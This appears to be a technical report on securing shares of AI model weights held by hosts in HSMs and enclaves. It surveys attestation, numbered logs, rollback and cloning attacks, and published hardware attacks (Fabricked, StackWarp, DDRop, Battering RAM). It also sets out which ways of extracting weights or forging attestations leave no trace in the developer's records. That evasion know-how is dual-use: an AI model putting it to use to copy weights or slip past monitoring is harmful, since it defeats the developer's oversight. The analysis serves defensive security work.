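The sensors had nothing to detect because the attack ran entirely as a program on the server. Bédrune and Campana do not report what an audit log would have shown. An outside auditor might have noticed the crash reports and restarts that followed some failed attempts, or the restart that followed the installation of a program. But the finished attack was reliable, and code with full control of the card could presumably have falsified later log entries. The researchers had already used the log to send data from their debugging tools to the server.

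The maker corrected the flaws quickly, and Bédrune and Campana tested the new firmware before its release. They considered the correction to the firmware-signing flaw only partial, because an attacker could reinstall an older version and exploit the flaw there. They did not name the maker, but Surdhar (2019), in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, identifies it as Thales/Gemalto and states that Entrust's own modules block downgrades to vulnerable firmware. Surdhar was Entrust's chief security officer, so this is a competitor's account. The attack shows that a module with a Level 3 certificate for its casing can still have serious software flaws, though it is not evidence about every model on the market.

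The study also assumed that the card's administrators were honest, but a host that intends to pool its share would be a dishonest one. The card let administrators install their own programs, which ran with full privileges, so a host that controlled the administrative roles could have read out the secrets without exploiting the hash flaw. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some of the administrative rights. On the 4770, for example, IBM lets customers require signatures from several administrators before the card accepts an administrative command, and the developer could be an administrator whose signature the host needs.

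### Releasing the key only to an enclave

An attacker needs none of these attacks while an ordinary server runs the model, because the HSM gives the server the file key on request. The obvious countermeasure is to release the key only to an enclave that passes attestation.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes such a system for a very similar case, in which a company licenses an expensive model to a customer and fears the customer will copy it. The approved program decrypts the weights in the memory of a protected virtual machine.

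This blocks the easy way to copy the share, because the host's administrator no longer receives the file key and the approved code contains no instruction to save the share elsewhere. It also makes the HSM's own software more important, because a host that could extract the wrapping key with an attack like Bédrune and Campana's would not need an enclave's attestation.

The log still gains one entry per release. If the host extracts the share from the enclave's memory an hour later, it sends no command to the HSM, so the log is the same as if the host had made no copy. If the host obtains the key with a false attestation, the log shows an ordinary successful release. Any evidence of the copy would have to come from the enclave or its attestation records.

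## What do attestation records show, and what can a host leave out?

An HSM's log ends when the module releases the file key. An enclave adds another kind of record, the signed attestation that the host must supply to get the key, and the developer can keep a copy. Suppose host A runs its 56 GB share in a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor and restarts it twice a year. The developer runs the key service on its own premises.

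### From launch to key release

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, describe the sequence for AMD's design in *AMD SEV-SNP*. They say Intel's and Arm's designs follow the same structure and differ mostly in naming and detail.

The sequence starts with the measurement. An AMD server chip contains a small separate processor, the Secure Processor, which runs its own firmware. When host A starts the virtual machine, the Secure Processor goes through the starting memory page by page and updates a running hash, or digest:

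new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, its address, its type, its permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each digest is part of the input to the next, so the final value, called the measurement, changes if host A alters a single byte, loads a page at a different address or loads the pages in a different order. The measurement typically covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state.

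Next, the key service sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number used only once. The virtual machine generates a new key pair, hashes the nonce together with the public key, and asks the Secure Processor for an attestation. The hash goes in a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with any data. The Secure Processor adds the measurement, the firmware versions and the security settings, and signs the result, which is about 1 KB long.

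The service then checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads back to AMD. It also checks the nonce, because an old one would mean that host A was replaying an earlier attestation. The measurement must be on the developer's approved list, and the setting that permits debugging must be off. The service checks the patch level by comparing the firmware and microcode versions with a minimum, and it rejects older ones that have known flaws. The newest attestation format also lists which security fixes were active at launch and which are active now.

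If the checks succeed, the service encrypts the file key with the virtual machine's public key. Host A can relay the encrypted key but cannot read it, because the private key is inside the enclave. The virtual machine decrypts the share into its memory and starts work.

### What a stored attestation proves

The service can file each attestation with the nonce and the time on its own clock. The attestation contains no timestamp, but nobody could have produced it before the service sent the nonce. It therefore shows that the approved program was running at that point, unless someone forged it or relayed it from another machine.

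The attestation record normally also identifies the chip. If the July restart came from a different machine than the January one, the developer can see the change and ask about it. However, AMD offers cloud providers an alternative signing key whose certificates leave out the chip's identity, because some providers do not want customers to fingerprint their hardware. A developer who accepts that key cannot tell whether the share has moved.

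The measurement covers only what the host loads at launch. It does not include files that the virtual machine opens later, code that it downloads, or changes in its memory. Confidential AI had this problem with its service for releasing keys to model weights. Its attestations describe a whole machine, so two programs on one machine had the same attestation, although only one should get the weights. The company had to add a separate identity for each program, and its scheme withholds the key even from the approved program if someone starts it with different arguments. Without such a check, host A might launch the approved operating system and then run its own export program inside it.

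A measurement also identifies a program without describing what it does. Asad and colleagues point out that the attestation for a program with a backdoor is as valid as any other, and that the verifier has to know which measurements belong to trustworthy software.

Attestations do not record reads of memory. If the virtual machine restarts twice a year, the developer has two attestations, each describing one moment. The developer could request one every hour, or 8,760 a year, but they would all contain the same measurement, because the hardware computes it only at launch. They would show that the virtual machine was still running and whether its firmware was up to date. If host A read the enclave's memory from outside in March, the attestations from before and after could be identical apart from their nonces.

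*HOT Protocol* (Volnov, Kuksa and Zhevlakov, 2025) describes a network that resembles the proposal for weights. It splits cryptocurrency signing keys among several nodes, each of which keeps its share in an enclave. The paper lists regular re-attestation as one defence against a coalition that reads shares from memory. Re-attestation can expose a node that has switched to other code, but not one whose operator has read the memory without changing the software.

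### A program that exports the share

Attestation records are most useful against theft by software. Host A could write a version of the approved program that saves the decrypted share to disk. But changing even one line gives the program a new measurement, so the key service refuses to release the key, and the developer keeps a record of the refused request. To succeed, host A would need someone to approve the new measurement, perhaps a bribed employee of the developer.

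Publishing every approval makes this harder to hide. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google publishes its approvals of programs that process data uploaded from phones. Google signs the hash of each approved program and publishes the signature in Rekor, an append-only log run by an independent non-profit. Others can detect whether an entry has been changed or removed. The log also issues an inclusion proof, a signed confirmation that it contains the entry, and a phone can refuse to send data to any program that lacks one. Anyone who watches the log for Google's signature can therefore list every program that a phone that does so could accept.

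The key service would release the key to the weight file only when a program's measurement came with an inclusion proof, which shows that the measurement is in a public log. A program that exports the weights would then need its own entry in the log, and that entry would remain after the theft for the other hosts to find.

But the entry is only a hash, so to learn what the program does, a reader needs its source code and build instructions that reproduce exactly the same file. Google publishes both for the programs that matter to privacy, but an AI developer may not want to reveal how it runs its best model. Eichner and colleagues mention that a system could require a second signature from an independent auditor, who could inspect the code in private. As of March 2025, Google's production system did not require one.

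A published log doesn't help if an approved program has a security flaw, because the host can exploit the flaw without changing the measurement. Host A could also get at the share by starting an old version that the developer has since found to be unsafe, because an append-only log still lists it. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) calls this a software rollback attack. The key service therefore needs its own list of versions that are still acceptable, and the developer has to remove old ones promptly.

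### Numbering each use

A log of approved programs shows what a host could run, but the developer needs records of events to learn what it actually ran. The host may be the one who forwards those records. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, point out that nobody can verify that a log is complete if the party under audit can omit entries. Making the log append-only protects the entries already in it but doesn't stop the host from withholding new ones.

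*On Verifiable TEE and Slashable Threshold Networks*, the note on threshold decryption, proposes numbering an enclave's signed records because a dishonest node could otherwise withhold one unnoticed.

Suppose host A's enclave takes part in two of the developer's queries and signs records 41 and 42. Host A and its partners then run a secret query. The enclave signs record 43, which host A deletes. The developer's next query produces record 44. The developer now has records 41, 42 and 44, so it can see that the record of one use is missing. Host A cannot renumber record 44 as 43 because it does not have the enclave's signing key. It can only hide the gap by withholding record 44 and all later records, and to do that it must stop serving the model.

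Host A could also hand over record 43, hoping that nobody examines it closely. Each record should therefore include a hash of the query, so that the developer can check it against the queries it sent. Similarly, in the network that Volnov and colleagues describe, an intermediary signs each request before passing it to the nodes, and the signed requests appear in the nodes' public logs.

Numbering also helps against colluding hosts that query the model together without copying anything, because every such query goes through the enclaves and advances their counters. But reading the share directly from memory doesn't involve a call to the enclave, so the counter doesn't advance. If host A copied the entire share between records 42 and 43, the developer would still receive both records with no gap in the numbering.

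### Crashes and restored copies

Host A can also try to hide a query by causing a crash. It withholds record 43, cuts the power and reports a failure. If the enclave kept its counter only in memory, the count restarts, and the developer cannot tell whether the last record before the crash was number 42 or 60.

Encrypting the counter before saving it to disk does not stop the host from resetting it. Host A can keep a copy of the file from when the counter stood at 42 and restore it after the secret query. The developer's next query then becomes number 43 again, and the developer sees 41, 42, 43 and 44 with no gap. This is called a rollback attack, and it does not require the host to decrypt the file.

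The usual defence is a monotonic counter, which the hardware can increase but never decrease. In the earlier systems that Burke and colleagues describe, the software hashes its state, combines the hash with the current counter value and signs the result. When it loads the state again, it checks that the signed counter value matches the hardware counter. If the signed value is 42 and the hardware counter is at 43, the state is out of date and the software rejects it.

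The first version of SGX came with such counters. Most newer designs, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, lack them, according to Burke and colleagues, so they need a separate security chip, an HSM, or a counter service elsewhere. A developer that already runs a key service could keep the counter there, out of the host's reach.

If the enclave answers a query before it advances the counter, host A can cut the power between the two steps, and the use leaves no record. If it advances the counter first, an honest host that loses power between the steps leaves a gap in the count. The second order is safer for the developer, but it means that the sequence 41, 42, 44 doesn't prove cheating. In the network of Volnov and colleagues, a node can lose part of its deposit for unstable operation, so a host that claims a crash risks that loss. The nodes' logs also include reports of unavailable nodes,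 which would make a pattern of suspicious crashes easier to see.

Google's system discourages operators from erasing the history. A program called the ledger holds the keys to the phones' data and records each use. It can also enforce limits, such as allowing a program to process the data only once. In the simplest version, the keys and the records exist only in the memory of one enclave, so an operator who restarts it to wipe the records also loses the keys. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that rollback protection becomes more complicated when several machines share the ledger to survive failures. A model developer could accept the simple version more easily than Google, because the developer still has the weights and can send the host a newly encrypted share if the keys are lost.

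### Clones

Host A could instead run two copies of the enclave at once. Briongos and Soriente (2023) studied this for Intel's SGX in *No Forking Way*. SGX does not limit how many enclaves a host starts from the same program on one machine, and all of them have the same identity. If one enclave seals a secret to disk (encrypts it under a key that depends on the machine and on the program or its developer), the others can decrypt it. Intel acknowledges that it has no mechanism for telling such enclaves apart.

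The host cannot duplicate the memory of a running enclave, and an enclave on another machine cannot open the sealed file. The clones therefore have to start from the saved state on the same machine. Suppose both load it when the counter is at 42. The first works on the developer's queries and signs records 43 and 44, which host A forwards. The second works on the conspirators' queries and signs its own records 43 and 44, which host A deletes.

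A monotonic counter does not necessarily prevent this, because both clones find the correct value when they start. The attack works only if both run at the same time, between one saved state and the next, because a clone started later would load the newer state. Briongos and Soriente examined 72 published SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 already used monotonic counters against rollback. Other researchers had proposed counters as the repair for one of them, BI-SGX, and the team showed that cloning still worked against the repaired version.

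Their solution, CloneBuster, lets an enclave check for clones of itself. Programs on the same processor share its cache, a small and fast memory. Every enclave running the same program fills the same part of the cache with its own data and repeatedly measures how long the data takes to read. If a clone is running, the two keep pushing each other's data out, which slows the reads in a recognisable pattern. The detector reached an F1 score of up to 0.999, where 1 would mean no missed clones and no false alarms, and slowed applications by at most 4%. A follow-up paper, *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026), reports a score of up to 0.99 even when another program is using the cache heavily.

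CloneBuster detects clones only within one machine. The host can also block any warning the enclave sends to the developer, because the warning has to pass through the host's network. A better design would have the enclave stop working when it detects a clone.

Key release can also reveal a clone if the approved program never saves the file key to disk, because each new enclave then has to request the key from the developer's service, which would see an extra release. On AMD's chips, each virtual machine also gets its own memory key, even if two start from identical files, so a clone cannot simply read the first one's share. But host A could claim that the first enclave had crashed, obtain the key for a second and keep both running. The developer's records would show one failure and one restart, as they would after a real crash. The approved program could be written to stop when its permission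 expires, but it would need a reliable clock, and Eichner and colleagues note that secure time is difficult to obtain inside an enclave.

A clone or a restored copy lets colluding hosts use the model without the developer's knowledge, but it doesn't give the host its share in readable form. The host could also test attacks on a clone, crashing it repeatedly while the original answers queries as usual.

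### Signed statements of what the enclave did

A number shows that the enclave did something, but not what it did. In *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024), the hardware also signs a description of the work. The system is for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together while each keeps its own data. A participant could cheat by altering its data or skipping a step.

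ExclaveFL runs each task in a separate protected virtual machine. The virtual machine then hashes the task's inputs and outputs and obtains an attestation that contains these hashes and the measurement of the code. The participant signs the attestation and adds it to an append-only ledger. An auditor compares the output hashes of each task with the input hashes of the next. If a participant changed data between tasks, the hashes do not match. If a participant skipped a step, such as adding the random noise that hides individual people's data, the chain of records has a gap.

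This added an overhead of up to 9% when training the larger models in the tests, including GPT-2, and 29% for a very small one. Creating an attestation took 8 milliseconds and signing it took 14. Hashing took 675 milliseconds per gigabyte. At that rate, hashing a 56 GB share would take about 38 seconds and an 8 TB share an hour and a half. Those delays are acceptable when the host loads the share, but not at every query. The messages in a single query are much smaller, so signing would probably account for most of the added time.

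Such statements could show that host A's enclave loaded the right share and sent only the expected messages to the other hosts, but not that someone had read the share from memory. Guo and colleagues designed the system assuming that outsiders may be able to read everything in the virtual machine, because most of the known enclave vulnerabilities they examined break secrecy. They call their proposed environment an "exclave" because it guarantees only that the code runs correctly. That is enough for their application, where the data never leaves its owner in readable form, but the purpose of protecting a share of model weights is to keep it secret.

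A host that can read the virtual machine's memory can also undermine the records. On current AMD chips, that memory contains the key the virtual machine uses to request attestations from the Secure Processor. Guo and colleagues warn that anyone who obtains this key can request attestations with false statements about what the program did. Host A could then fill in a missing number 43 itself. The researchers' design would remove the key from the virtual machine, but this requires changing the chip's firmware, and their prototype ran on ordinary SEV-SNP machines.

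### Which events to record

A node in a sealed auction should use its key share only when the auction closes, so every other use is suspicious. A host uses its share of the weights in every inference, perhaps thousands of times a day. Thousands of signed records would mostly confirm that the model was working. For these routine uses a signed running total may be enough, which the developer can compare with the number of queries it sent. Rarer events deserve a full record:

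| Event | Expected frequency | What an unexpected one could mean | Where the record comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the share | Each planned restart | A clone or a second machine | The developer's key service |
| Migration | When the host replaces a machine | A copy still running on the old machine | The key service, if the new machine needs its approval |
| Code update | A few times a year | A program that exports the share | The public log of approved programs |
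| Export of the share | Never | A copy in the host's hands | Only the approved program itself |

The host cannot easily suppress the first three, because each needs a key, an approval or a published entry from outside. Migration needs particular care if the records are numbered. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes a system that moves the counter along with the enclave. If the counter stood at 44 on the old machine, the new machine starts its own counter at zero and adds 44, so the next use is number 45. If the old value does not load correctly, the process ends.

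Someone also has to read the records. In the network of Volnov and colleagues, the nodes' signed logs cover signing requests, check results, errors and unavailable nodes. Anyone may inspect these logs and pay a fee to open a dispute, and a successful challenger receives part of the penalty.

Export is the only event the developer can rule out in advance. The approved program needs no export function, because a host that loses its share can get a new one from the developer. Without that function, someone copying the share would have to exploit a flaw in the program or read its memory from outside, and the program would not record either action.

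## Can a host read a share out of an enclave without leaving a trace?

Even if the approved program cannot export the share, host A can attack the processor's protection and read the share from the running virtual machine's memory. Intel and AMD designed their enclaves to withstand this, but researchers broke into both companies' products several times in 2025 and 2026.

Signs of such an attack can appear inside the virtual machine, in the developer's records or in the server room, which the host controls.

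### Attacks that need only software

Host A controls the boot firmware, or BIOS, which sets up the server when it starts, and the hypervisor, which then creates and runs the virtual machines. AMD's SEV-SNP is supposed to protect a virtual machine even if both are malicious. Besides encrypting the memory, the chip keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page, so that only the owner can change that page. The Secure Processor, which also signs attestations, sets up this table when the server starts.

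Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) of ETH Zurich attacked that setup in *FABRICKED*. The parts of an AMD chip exchange data over an internal network called Infinity Fabric. The researchers showed that hostile software can change the routes on this network so that the Secure Processor completes its setup without the protection in place. The host can then read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge attestations. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack succeeded every time and required no physical access.

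The host could also switch on debug mode, which opens a virtual machine's memory to inspection. The developer's key service checks that this mode is off before releasing the file key. But Tom's Hardware reports that the attacker can switch it on after the attestation, and that the virtual machine does not detect the change. The developer's copy of the attestation would still show debug mode as off, because it was off when the attestation was made.

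Fabricked works while the server is starting, so host A would need a restart. It already has two planned restarts a year, and the developer expects a key release at each one. The altered boot firmware would not change the measurement, which covers what the host loads into the virtual machine, not the server's own firmware.

Three related attacks exploit the connection between the Secure Processor and the rest of the chip:

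- **BreakFAST:** Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, tricked the Secure Processor into writing values that the attacker had chosen.
- **Staleus:** This attack causes the Secure Processor and the main processor to work from different versions of the same memory. *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP* describes the result as read and write access "within a fully attested CVM", or confidential virtual machine.
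- **Mior:** The website *Mior* (2026) explains how an attacker can divert the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device under the attacker's control. The startup checks succeed, but essential memory protections are missing. Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, notes that Mior requires control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, which host A has.

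Other attacks target a virtual machine that is already running. A team at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center found StackWarp, which lets a malicious host interfere with a virtual machine from a program on the same processor core. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the team ran its own code with the highest privileges inside a protected virtual machine. The team also recovered a 2,048-bit private key from one faulty signature. In principle that signature is evidence, because anyone who checked it would find it invalid, but it has to reach the developer over host A's network, and host A can discard it.

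Skyfall, which became public in the same week as Mior, collects data that a virtual machine leaves behind in the processor's cache. *SKYFALL* says the attack exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of attacks. The attack only reads data, so the virtual machine would have no altered data to find.

### What a security fix reveals about the past

AMD has issued firmware updates against Fabricked, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer would also want to know whether a host had used the attack before installing the update.

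Suppose host A starts its server in January with the vulnerable firmware and in July with the corrected version. The two attestations list the firmware versions, so the developer can tell that the share spent six months on a vulnerable machine, but every honest host with the same processor would have the same record. The update changes how the server starts from July onwards but doesn't reveal how the network routes were set in January. If the January attestation had covered those routes, the attack would have been visible at the time. Restarting to install the update also clears the server's memory, which might have contained the last direct evidence.

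The altered boot firmware would be evidence while it stayed on the server, but host A can restore the original during the same restart, before an inspector arrives.

A developer can respond to a published flaw by withholding the key from machines without the fix. This does not help with flaws the host knows about but the developer doesn't. AMD released its main StackWarp fixes in July and October 2025, and the public announcement followed in January 2026. A host that had found the flaw in early 2025 could have copied its share while its firmware was up to date.

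### Circuit boards between processor and memory

Attackers with physical access can also tamper with the memory outside the processor. A memory module carries a small chip that reports the module's size to the server. In BadRAM, an attack published in 2024, the attacker changes the chip's data so that it reports more memory than the module has. Two addresses then lead to the same physical memory. The processor blocks access through one of them, but the attacker can use the other.

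According to *Rogue Memory*, a page about BadRAM, the server can prevent the attack by checking for duplicate addresses when it starts. Intel already had such a check, and AMD added one. The first version of SGX almost entirely resisted the attack, according to the same page, because its memory had integrity and freshness protection.

Battering RAM (2025), from the same team as BadRAM, gets around the startup check with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory module. The board can stay inactive during startup, so that the check finds ordinary memory, and start interfering once the server is running. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that this takes "just a flip of a switch".

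Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium built the board with colleagues in Birmingham, and it cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It worked against both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. On SGX, the researchers recorded encrypted data from a genuine enclave and replayed it into their own enclave, where they could read it (Keysight, 2025). On SEV-SNP, they made a backdoored virtual machine pass attestation as genuine. The attack works only with DDR4, an older type of memory, and does not apply directly to DDR5 or to Intel's TDX.

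DDR5's new command format blocks the address-swapping trick, so De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer that drops selected writes instead. If a memory location contains 41 and the processor writes 42, dropping the write leaves 41 in place, and without freshness protection the processor later accepts 41 as current. An attacker who can preserve old data in the tables that control access to memory can gain access that the processor should refuse.

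The parts cost $159 per board when the team built ten, not counting research and assembly, and the design is public. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the attacker needs one brief visit to the server, then does everything else in software.

The attack also weakens CoVault's defence of placing each share in a different manufacturer's enclave, because DDRop affects Intel's TDX and server SGX as well as AMD's SEV-SNP. Its effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Using both Intel and AMD would therefore still make pooling the shares harder, though less so than if the two manufacturers' weaknesses were unrelated.

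### DDRop under TDX's two modes

If host B runs its share under Intel's TDX, what it can do with DDRop depends on the integrity mode. TDX has a default *logical integrity* mode and a *cryptographic integrity* mode, which adds the optional 28-bit check value (Intel, 2026).

| What the researchers did | Default mode | Stricter mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read another virtual machine's private memory | Yes | Not shown |
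| Switched another virtual machine into debug mode | Yes | Not shown |
| Gave a false measurement to a virtual machine of their own | Yes | Yes |

The debug-mode attack is the most direct threat to a share. The researchers turned on debug mode in a victim's virtual machine, copied its memory in readable form and put the original data back. Each attempt had a 50% chance of switching the mode on, so four attempts would be enough about 94% of the time. The victim kept running with its attestation status unchanged, and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it "showed no sign of tampering". If host B did this to the virtual machine with its share, the approved program would keep answering queries, and a new attestation would not reveal the copying.

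The stricter mode prevents an attacker from tampering with another virtual machine's memory, because each virtual machine has its own encryption key. But host B can still create a virtual machine that contains an export program and give it the measurement of the approved one. The hardware then signs an attestation containing the false measurement.

The second attack needs a new key, so host B has to send the false attestation to the key service, which records the request. The record looks like an ordinary successful release, but a developer who expected no restart that week could ask about it. With the default mode, host B can read the share from the machine that already has it, without sending the key service a request.

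### How much "without leaving any trace" covers

KU Leuven states that attackers with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM "without leaving any trace". The university bases this claim on how the attack works, and its announcement does not describe a forensic examination of an attacked server. The DDRop result concerns signs in the victim's virtual machine. Neither source shows that an investigator with access to the building would find no trace.

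Installing a board involves visible steps. Someone has to open the server and take out a memory module. The server normally has to be off for this, and the next start adds a key release to the developer's log. Removing the board requires another shutdown and leads to another key release.

Host A can fit this into its normal schedule. It inserts the board during the January restart, copies the share in the following months, and removes the board during the July restart. The developer's log shows two key releases that year, the same as for an honest host. If host A doesn't want to wait until January, it can report a broken memory module, which would explain both the extra restart and the open case.

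The server room may also hold evidence of an attack, from camera recordings, entry records and perhaps a switch that detects when someone opens the case. KU Leuven gives maintenance staff and government surveillance as examples of who might carry out the attack. The host's cameras might catch a dishonest technician, but in the proposal for weights the host is the attacker and can delete the recordings. Employees who did the work or saw it would still know about it, and their knowledge may be the hardest evidence for the host to remove.

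Earlier DDR5 interposer boards were easier to detect because, as De Meulemeester and colleagues point out, they needed bulky equipment and forced the memory to run more slowly. Their own board is compact, takes minutes to install and works at full speed, so the model would not slow down in a way that another host might notice.

On some machines, the attacker may not have to open the case. A team from Birmingham and Durham universities used a script to achieve an effect like BadRAM's on Windows 11, which was possible because several manufacturers let software change the memory module's information chip. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) reports that the script automatically changes the chip, reboots the computer and disables the antivirus program. The team also extracted data from Windows' own enclaves. Its survey covered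 consumer memory, so the result does not show that servers with the newer startup checks are vulnerable.

AMD and Intel do not intend to close the physical route. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks and that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel takes a similar position on Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, and does not plan to issue a formal vulnerability notice, though it recommends the stricter mode as additional protection. SC Media reports that both companies also consider DDRop out of scope and that no simple software patch can fix it.

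After Fabricked, firmware versions gave a developer limited evidence of which hosts were safe, because it could separate those with the update from those without it. DDRop has no such update, so a developer cannot tell from the firmware version which hosts are safe.

### Attacks sorted by the evidence they leave

GPUThor, an attack on NVIDIA graphics cards, leaves much more evidence. Researchers at the University of Toronto used an ordinary program to access the card's memory so intensively that neighbouring bits changed value, and they eventually gained full control of the computer. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026), the attack made one card with error correction reset every two hours, which ended all programs running on it. Within a day the card marked itself as faulty.

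If a card like that held host A's share, the model would stop answering about twelve times a day, and the developer would notice. But GPUThor affects four types of workstation card and does not target enclaves. It also gives an outsider control of the computer. Host A already has that control, so it has no reason to use GPUThor to copy its share.

The table below starts with the attacks that leave the least evidence for the developer to find. The last three columns are for the case where the attacker owns the server, and they combine the researchers' results with what the key service would record.

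| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the attacker obtained | Signs during the attack | What remains afterwards | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyfall (AMD) | Hypervisor | None | Data left in the processor's cache | None expected, since it only reads | Probably nothing | Nobody outside the host |
| StackWarp (AMD) | Hypervisor | None | A private key; control of the virtual machine | A faulty signature, in the key theft | The signature, if anyone keeps it | Its recipient, if the host forwards it |
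| Fabricked and Mior (AMD) | Hypervisor and BIOS | None | All of the virtual machine's memory; forged attestations | A restart | A normal key release; altered firmware until the host replaces it | The developer sees only the release |
| DDRop, default TDX mode | The same, plus a brief visit to the server | $159 | The virtual machine's readable memory | A restart to insert the board | A normal key release; the board until the host removes it | The developer sees only the release |
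| Battering RAM (SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4) | Control of the server, plus access to its motherboard | Under €50 | Readable enclave data on SGX; a false attestation on SEV-SNP | A restart to insert the board | As for DDRop, with another release if the host uses the false attestation | The developer sees only the releases |
| DDRop, stricter TDX mode | As in default mode | $159 | A false attestation for the host's own virtual machine | A restart, then a request for the key | An additional key release | The developer |
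| GPUThor (workstation GPUs, no enclave) | An ordinary program | None | Control of the computer | A reset about every two hours | A card that reports itself faulty | The host; the developer notices the interruptions |

Several of these attacks leave entries in the developer's records, but these are mostly key releases that would also occur at an honest host. An investigator would need a reason to suspect host A before examining its firmware or opening its server, and by then the host could have restored both.

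### Whether the size of a share protects it

A share of 56 GB or 8 TB is much larger than the secrets that researchers usually steal to demonstrate an attack. Some attacks extract data slowly, and a slow theft gives others more time to notice. The table shows how long it would take to read out a share at three speeds, chosen only for illustration:

| Reading speed | 32-byte key | 56 GB share | 8 TB share |
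|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KB per second | 0.03 seconds | 1.8 years | 254 years |
| 1 MB per second | Almost instant | 16 hours | 93 days |
| 1 GB per second | Almost instant | 56 seconds | 2.2 hours |

The host already has the encrypted share on disk and needs only the 32-byte file key to decrypt it. The key is 1.75 billion times smaller than the share, so even at the lowest speed, which is far too slow to copy the whole share, an attack can still be fast enough to steal the key.

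The developer could have the approved program erase the file key as soon as it has decrypted the share, so that the key is in memory only while the share loads. But Host A controls the disk and could supply the encrypted file very slowly to keep the key in memory longer. It can also try again to read the key at the next restart.

The program would have to erase both the file key and the private key that the virtual machine used to decrypt it. Host A relayed the encrypted file key from the developer's service and could have saved a copy of that message. If the private key were still in memory months later, Host A could extract it, decrypt the saved message and recover the file key.

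Even then, the share stays in memory for as long as the model runs. Fabricked, Mior and DDRop in default mode give the host general access to the virtual machine's memory, so it can read the share directly. StackWarp lets a host run its own code inside the virtual machine, and that code could export the share after the attestation. Erasing the keys would mainly help against attacks that recover small amounts of data.

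Wilke showed that an attacker can learn about the contents of encrypted memory by watching which blocks change. Stored weights don't change while the model runs, so their encrypted blocks stay the same and reveal little this way. The virtual machine's keys and intermediate results are easier targets because calculations using them change memory.

Patterns of memory access also reveal little about a share. AMD's *TDXRay* describes an attack in which a host traces which small blocks of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. But in a matrix multiplication, the program reads every weight in the same order whatever its value, so the host would learn that the program had used a weight, but not what the weight was.

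Small keys matter just as much when a share runs on accelerators. A virtual machine on the main processor receives the file key and decrypts the share before it reaches the accelerators. An H100 has no memory slot into which an attacker could fit an interposer, but a host that stole the file key from the main processor would not have to attack any accelerator, even if an 8 TB share were spread over 28 B300s.

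An attestation key is equally small. The Hacker News (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack on DDR5 servers that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000. A host with a stolen attestation key can request the file key directly from the developer's service, without reading anything from the approved virtual machine.

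## Can a share be sent to a machine that only pretends to be an enclave?

Host B runs its share under Intel's TDX. It can copy the share without touching that enclave if it steals an attestation key from any processor that the developer accepts. With that key, host B can sign a false statement that the approved program is running in a genuine enclave. The developer's service then releases the file key to a program in ordinary memory, where host B can copy the decrypted share like any other file.

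### What the developer's records would show

Host B already has the encrypted share and needs only the file key. An ordinary program on host B requests the file key just as the approved virtual machine would. The program fills in an attestation with the values that the developer's service expects and signs it with the stolen key.

Every check succeeds. The signature leads back to Intel because the stolen key is genuine, and host B has the approved measurement from its earlier attestations. The service then encrypts the file key for this program instead of an enclave, so host B can decrypt it.

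The developer's records show a valid release to approved code. If the real enclave was already running, the developer may wonder why anyone requested a key that week. Host B can avoid this by waiting until its planned restart in July, then leaving the enclave off and running the model entirely in ordinary memory. The developer then sees the two releases it expected that year and correct answers to its queries.

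The other records lose their value too. If the developer asks for a new attestation every hour, the program signs one each time. It also holds the key that signs the numbered records of use, so it can number them however host B likes.

### Early thefts of attestation keys

Researchers were extracting attestation keys from Intel processors well before 2025. In SGX, Intel supplies a quoting enclave that holds the attestation key and signs for all the other enclaves. In 2020, *SGAxe* described an attack that used CacheOut, a leak through the processor's cache, to obtain the key that protected the quoting enclave's stored secrets, including the attestation key. Intel's software erased such keys immediately after use, but the attack still read them in the short time they were in memory. A program that erases the file key immediately after decrypting a share therefore makes theft harder but doesn't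 rule it out.

A later case with Blu-ray discs closely resembles the theft of a share. In *SoK*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues studied PowerDVD, the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-rays on PCs. Its maker, CyberLink, ran a server that sent disc decryption keys to an enclave on the customer's computer after a successful attestation. The researchers extracted attestation keys from an Intel processor that lacked the latest security updates. They then ran CyberLink's enclave code as an ordinary program and signed a false attestation for it. The server accepted the attestation and sent real keys, which the team used to play a disc on a Linux computer without SGX support.

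CyberLink accepted processors with known flaws because many of its customers would never install a firmware update. A developer with three hosts can be stricter, but it may have to wait for updates. Van Schaik and colleagues examined six SGX flaws and six motherboard manufacturers. After a flaw became public, the typical manufacturer took 52 days to release an update for half its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo took 125.

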